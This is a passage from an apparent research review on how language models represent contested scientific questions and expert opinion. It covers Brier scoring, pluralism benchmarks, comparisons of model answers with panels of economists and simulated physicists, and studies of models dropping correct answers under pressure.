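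p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero only when f equals p, so the model scores best when it states the right probability. The table compares three ways of answering the street question when A's probability is 60%. It counts a flat assertion as a probability of 100%.

| Model's answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Asserts A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time | 0.48 |
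| Always asserts A | 0.40 |
| Says that A has a 60% chance | 0.24 |

The first model has the worst score, even though its distribution of answers exactly matches the experts' mean confidence. The second model matches their unanimous vote.

This approach needs disputes that are settled after the model's training data ends, because current training data already includes the cause of ulcers. Such disputes are scarce, and 20 of them would give the same 11-point standard error as 20 experts. Disputes that end quickly may also be easier than those that last for decades, as the one over continental drift did. The dispute over interpretations of quantum mechanics may never be settled by experiment, because they mostly predict the same results. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, since a geologist who gave continental drift a 10% chance in 1930 may have judged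 the evidence of the time correctly.

The "outcome" is often a later expert consensus, so the method still depends partly on expert opinion. Its advantage is that the later experts have evidence the model could not have copied. Hallgren and colleagues apply the same principle to theories. They score each theory by the probability it gave to an observation before being updated on that observation, so a theory gets no credit for explaining a result afterward if it failed to predict it.

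### Which parts of the benchmarks carry over

Much of the existing machinery works for scientific questions, but most of the human data behind it does not.

| Type of test | What carries over | What must be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from survey answers | Formulas, baselines and checks on answer order | Public shares, with individual experts' confidence or later outcomes |
| Coverage and validity | Both formulas | A list of popular views, with hypotheses that specialists judge live on the evidence |
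| Ratings of whether people feel represented | Asking a hypothesis's supporters whether the answer states their case accurately | Asking whether the whole answer represents their view |
| Steerability | Arguing from a requested position | Scores that reward agreement with the position even when the evidence is invented |
| Sycophancy | Comparing answers with and without the user's stated belief | Nothing |

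Specialists will disagree about which hypotheses to take seriously. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the reference set for Overton pluralism vary between groups of people instead of assuming one accepted set. On quantum mechanics, researchers could report coverage separately for the hypotheses that experimentalists take seriously and those that foundations specialists do. Validity matters more here than for political opinion, because an extra hypothesis may be false as well as unpopular.

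Coverage and validity cannot detect false balance. Suppose specialists give one hypothesis a 95% chance and its only serious rival 5%, but a model presents the two as equally likely. The model still scores 1 on both coverage and validity. A benchmark also has to compare the probabilities the model presents with those the specialists give. In this example, the total variation distance between them is 0.45.

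## Tests on contested scientific questions and expert opinion

Some researchers have run similar tests on questions that specialists dispute. Most of these tests use experts' votes or questionnaire answers as the target, so they show whether a model resembles a group of experts, but not whether it weighs the evidence correctly. Apart from one large comparison with economists, these tests provide little evidence.

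### Balanced answers and one-sided judgments

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* tests five models on about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers. Of these, 84 are unsolved questions such as "Are there parallel universes?" In one task, each model answered the question and could call it debatable. In others, it judged short arguments for each side, written by another copy of itself, either by choosing the better one, with ties allowed, or by scoring each separately. It also judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on the unsolved questions, by calling them debatable, declaring a tie or giving equal scores.

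| Model | Answering | Choosing between arguments | Scoring arguments separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 87% | 0% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95% | 0% | 28% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 11% | 28% | 42% |

The models behaved similarly on 100 debate topics from ProCon.org, which cover politics, education, health and some science. On average, they were neutral in 95% of their answers but in only 7% of their choices between arguments, compared with 91% and 2% on the unsolved questions.

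The answers were balanced partly because the prompt offered a neutral option. In a pilot without one, GPT-4o often picked a side. A model can also call a question debatable without telling the user what the competing hypotheses are. The judgments are hard to interpret because a judge may prefer one of two essays for its better writing. When the models scored the arguments separately, the two sides' scores differed by only about 1.1 points out of 10.

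The evidence that models default to "no" on scientific debates with mixed results is much weaker. The paper illustrates the tendency with the question about cranberry juice but does not report how often it occurs. Its comparison with human answers covers moral, causal and linguistic questions, not scientific ones. A "no" may also be reasonable, since one answer to an unsolved question can be more probable than the other. To show that a model takes sides too readily, researchers would need to know how probable specialists consider each answer.

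### Models compared with a panel of economists

The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy and markets. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 45,983 of these responses, which 179 economists gave to 885 statements between 2011 and January 2026. Each model responded to every statement once, at a temperature of 0, in the role of "an expert academic economist", and gave a short reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

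The table shows the overall shares of answers. The economists' figures leave out the 18% of cases in which a panelist gave no opinion.

| Answer | Economists | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models almost never strongly agreed, and they chose "uncertain" half as often as the economists did. That rate varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing "uncertain" for 32.9% of the statements and xAI's Grok 4.1 for about 0.7%.

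A model's accuracy in this study is the share of statements on which it gave the panel's most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The economists gave that answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. A high score does not indicate pluralism, since a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%.

The models' answers were further from the most common one when the economists were more divided. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions, but this result is partly due to measuring distance from the most common answer. If a panel splits 35/33/32, 65% of the economists also differ from that answer. The economists' disagreement and uncertainty, together with the year of the poll, explained only about 9% of the variation in the models' errors.

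Some of the models' success may come from published results in their training data. Gürdal and Torul checked two models for a sudden change in accuracy on statements published after their training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point answer scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not clearly change. The newest models could not be tested this way because too few of the statements were published after their training data ended.

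The models were also more confident than the economists, with an average rating of 7.5 compared with 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence significantly on statements that divided the panel, but Grok 4.1 hardly did. Comparing votes alone would not show this difference.

Gürdal and Torul also looked for stronger opinions in the models' written reasons. They compared the embedding of each reason with those of five sample reasons, one for each possible answer, and converted the similarities into probabilities. This method gave "strongly agree" 22.3% of the probability. They suggest that preference training suppresses strong answers that the models' reasoning supports. However, they tested no base models, and the method may just add noise. For every model, the method's results correlated less well with the economists' average answers than the model's plain votes did. For GPT-5.2, the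 correlation was 0.40 with this method and 0.73 with plain votes.

The two methods also give different results on which economists the models resemble. Most models' votes matched those of economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, slightly more often than those of economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to those of MIT's Daron Acemoglu than to those of Hoover's John Cochrane on 346 statements where the two disagreed sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had simulated both men's views, so the second result compares the models with another model's output rather than with the economists' own statements.

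### Simulated physicists, philosophers and security experts

Other researchers have asked models to play individual experts. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) uses a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true," concern whether science describes the world as it really is. GPT-3.5 Turbo received a short profile of each person and rated the same statements. The model was released before the survey results, so it could not have memorized them.

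The simulated averages differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. However, the simulated ratings varied much too little, with standard deviations that were lower than the real ones by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. On some statements, the physicists' ratings were spread almost evenly over the whole scale, while the model's clustered around a middle value.

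The model also gave more consistent sets of answers than people did and understated the difference between the two professions. On a measure of belief in scientific realism, physicists scored 4.3 points higher than philosophers, but the simulated physicists scored only 2.3 points higher. The philosophers' profiles stated their position in the debate, which makes the close match in their averages less impressive. These results come from a single model released in 2023.

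*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports three tests with people who monitor organizations' computer systems for attacks. In the first, six models played six real professionals, ten times each, in a questionnaire about the use of AI in their work. The models' answers rarely matched those of the professionals. But the professionals also disagreed with each other, so job title, experience and industry may not be enough to predict a person's answers.

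In the second test, the models simulated the combined answers of 20 practitioners to a published survey about security alarms. The models assigned too much probability to rare options. This was not a chance result of sampling, because each model's distributions were nearly identical across ten runs.

The survey sample is a larger source of uncertainty. By the bound given earlier, a sample of 20 could differ from its population by an average total variation of up to 0.25 on a question with five options. A view that 5% of the profession holds would be missing from 36% of such samples. The survey may therefore have undercounted some options that seemed too common in the models' answers.

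The third test used yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models matched practitioners' answers poorly in every year and did not follow the changes in those answers over time. They did no better on surveys from before their training data ended. The researchers recommend using simulated experts to try out a questionnaire, but not to replace the people it is meant for.

### Extracting the balance of opinion from papers

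A model could also estimate what specialists think by reading their publications. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than the standard theory can explain. Physicists have disputed the cause for decades.

The researchers started with 179,538 papers from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A program grouped the papers by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0, "not relevant", to 5, "fully supportive". Of the roughly 18,000 papers, 5,446 had at least one score above zero.

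The explanations with the most support were fluctuations in magnetic order, interactions between electrons and crystal vibrations, and strong interactions among electrons. Support for them differed between families of materials and changed after major discoveries. The electron-vibration explanation dominated until the late 1980s, when the discovery of copper-based superconductors led to many rival explanations.

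The researchers tested the scores' stability on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the prompts and abstracts, varying the temperature, and substituting other models. The scores changed little, and the largest differences were between models. But if the sample resembled the full set, only about 15 of the 50 papers supported any mechanism, so much of the stability could come from repeatedly giving zeros to irrelevant papers. All the models were from OpenAI, so they could also share errors.

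Experts wrote 25 scored examples for the prompt, but Cheng and colleagues report no comparison in the main text between the model's scores and experts' scores for the same papers. They note that many of the patterns match what specialists already know. This is some evidence that the totals are sensible, but not that the model scores individual papers correctly.

Even perfect scores would not give the balance of opinion. The scale has no value for opposition, so a paper that argues against a mechanism can get the same zero as one that never mentions it. The totals also depend on how much each paper counts. In one version, the researchers multiplied each score by the paper's citations and gave more weight to recently invented techniques:

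adjusted score ∝ score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique in years)

With an adjustment for age, a 20-year-old technique counts 37% as much as a new one. This adjustment increased support for waves in the density of electric charge as a mechanism in copper-based superconductors. The researchers note that even they find it hard to agree completely on how to weigh the evidence.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), experts did check models' answers in the same field. Twelve specialists helped write 67 questions, and nine of them graded answers from six late-2024 systems without knowing which system wrote each answer. One criterion was a balanced perspective, meaning that the answer presents several views where specialists disagree. This criterion is close to a test of Overton pluralism for science.

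Google's NotebookLM, which drew on 1,726 experimental papers, gave more balanced answers than four assistants that searched the web. But the researchers had also told NotebookLM to summarize the major perspectives, so the source material may not explain the whole difference. The experts thought NotebookLM sometimes presented too many competing views.

All the systems had serious gaps. For a question about the evidence for one theory, the experts listed ten findings a full answer should include, and the best answers gave only a few. NotebookLM and another system missed relevant papers in their own collection because those papers did not mention the theory by name. One answer cited early evidence about how electrons pair in some of the materials but not the later work that revised it. The experts also found that models presented speculation as consensus.

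### Expert surveys that could serve as references

Some existing expert surveys would make good references for future tests. The PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers what they believed and what they thought other philosophers believed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) followed the same design with natural language processing researchers. The paper raises the possibility that social media and a few dominant voices distort a field's picture of itself. Models learn from published text, so they may acquire the same distorted picture. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's estimates of expert opinion are closer to the experts' own views or to their guesses about each other.

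Another advantage of forecasts is that researchers can eventually score them against events. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists and AI experts, who expect annual US economic growth to rise from 2.4% in 2025 to 3.5% by 2050 if AI progresses extremely fast by 2030. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also gives economists' reasons for their forecasts, such as shortages of energy and chips or the possibility of war. A benchmark could compare a model's forecasts with the experts' and measure how many of their reasons it covers.

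Another dataset could help separate political leanings from judgments about evidence. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) starts from 10,490 cause-and-effect claims in economics, each with the direction of the effect that the original paper found. Four models predicted which direction supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would each expect. Where the two expectations differ, researchers can check whether a model's errors favor one side. However, a model that disagrees with a paper's finding may still be right, because a single paper may not reflect the weight of evidence.

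Surveys of climate scientists could help test whether a model gives uniform answers because experts agree or because it tends to understate the range of opinion on any question. Specialists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the climate but are less certain how far temperatures will rise. A good model would give nearly the same answer every time to the first question and a range of answers to the second.

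### Justified agreement and lost alternatives

The narrowing that researchers found on political questions also appears in some of these tests. The simulated physicists and philosophers had too small a range of views, and the models in the economics study resembled each other more than the economists did. Pairs of models gave the same answer to a statement 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. The vote correlation was 0.65 between models and 0.37 between economists.

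The models' use of fewer answer options can explain about half of the gap between their 69.4% agreement and the economists' 39.1%. If votes were random draws from the overall shares in the table above, two models would still agree 44% of the time and two economists 28%. The models also agreed less with each other on statements where the economists agreed less. From the least to the most divisive third of the statements, agreement fell from 79.6% to 61.0% for the models and from 46.5% to 31.2% for the economists.

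Models that are allowed only one answer can all choose the majority's, even if each could describe the minority's view accurately, so agreement between models does not by itself show that they don't know the minority's view. Gürdal and Torul did not ask the models to estimate the panel's split or to present the opposing case, so their data cannot show whether the models lack that knowledge.

The findings missing from the superconductivity answers are better evidence of a real loss, because specialists judged them important and an ordinary reader would not have known they were missing. But the omissions may come from a poor search for relevant papers rather than from preference training. None of these studies compares base models with their tuned versions on scientific questions.

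Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. Models from different companies gave the same answer almost as often (69.2%) as models from the same company (70.8%), so asking a second company's assistant adds little variety. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses nine models as a panel to rate political positions, similarly treats the panel's variety as something to test rather than assume, because the models share much of their training text.

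Artificial disagreement can make models' answers worse. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with excerpts meant to settle it. After a model answered, the researchers told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt called it a specialist.

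Such changes improve accuracy only if a model corrects its mistakes much more readily than it abandons correct answers. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, the required ratio is:

rate of changing wrong answers / rate of changing correct answers > a / (1 − a)

To gain accuracy, a model that starts at 90% must therefore change wrong answers more than nine times as readily as correct ones. None of the five models in the main test reached its own threshold when a supposed specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. The researchers left out questions whose answer was "maybe", so the experiment shows how models lose justified agreement but not how they handle open disputes.

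Choosing between known answers is also different from proposing new hypotheses. Yang and colleagues found that on creative tasks, such as finding uses for a rope, models' ideas covered much less of the range of human ideas than a second group of people's did. The same may be true of scientific hypotheses, but creative tasks are only indirect evidence because their answers, unlike hypotheses, aren't true or false.

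Researchers could test this directly by giving scientists and models the same unexplained result, collecting the same number of hypotheses from each, and having specialists who don't know the source of each hypothesis judge which ones deserve investigation. The models' narrower range would be justified if they missed only hypotheses that the evidence already rules out, but real alternatives would be lost if they missed ones that specialists want to investigate.
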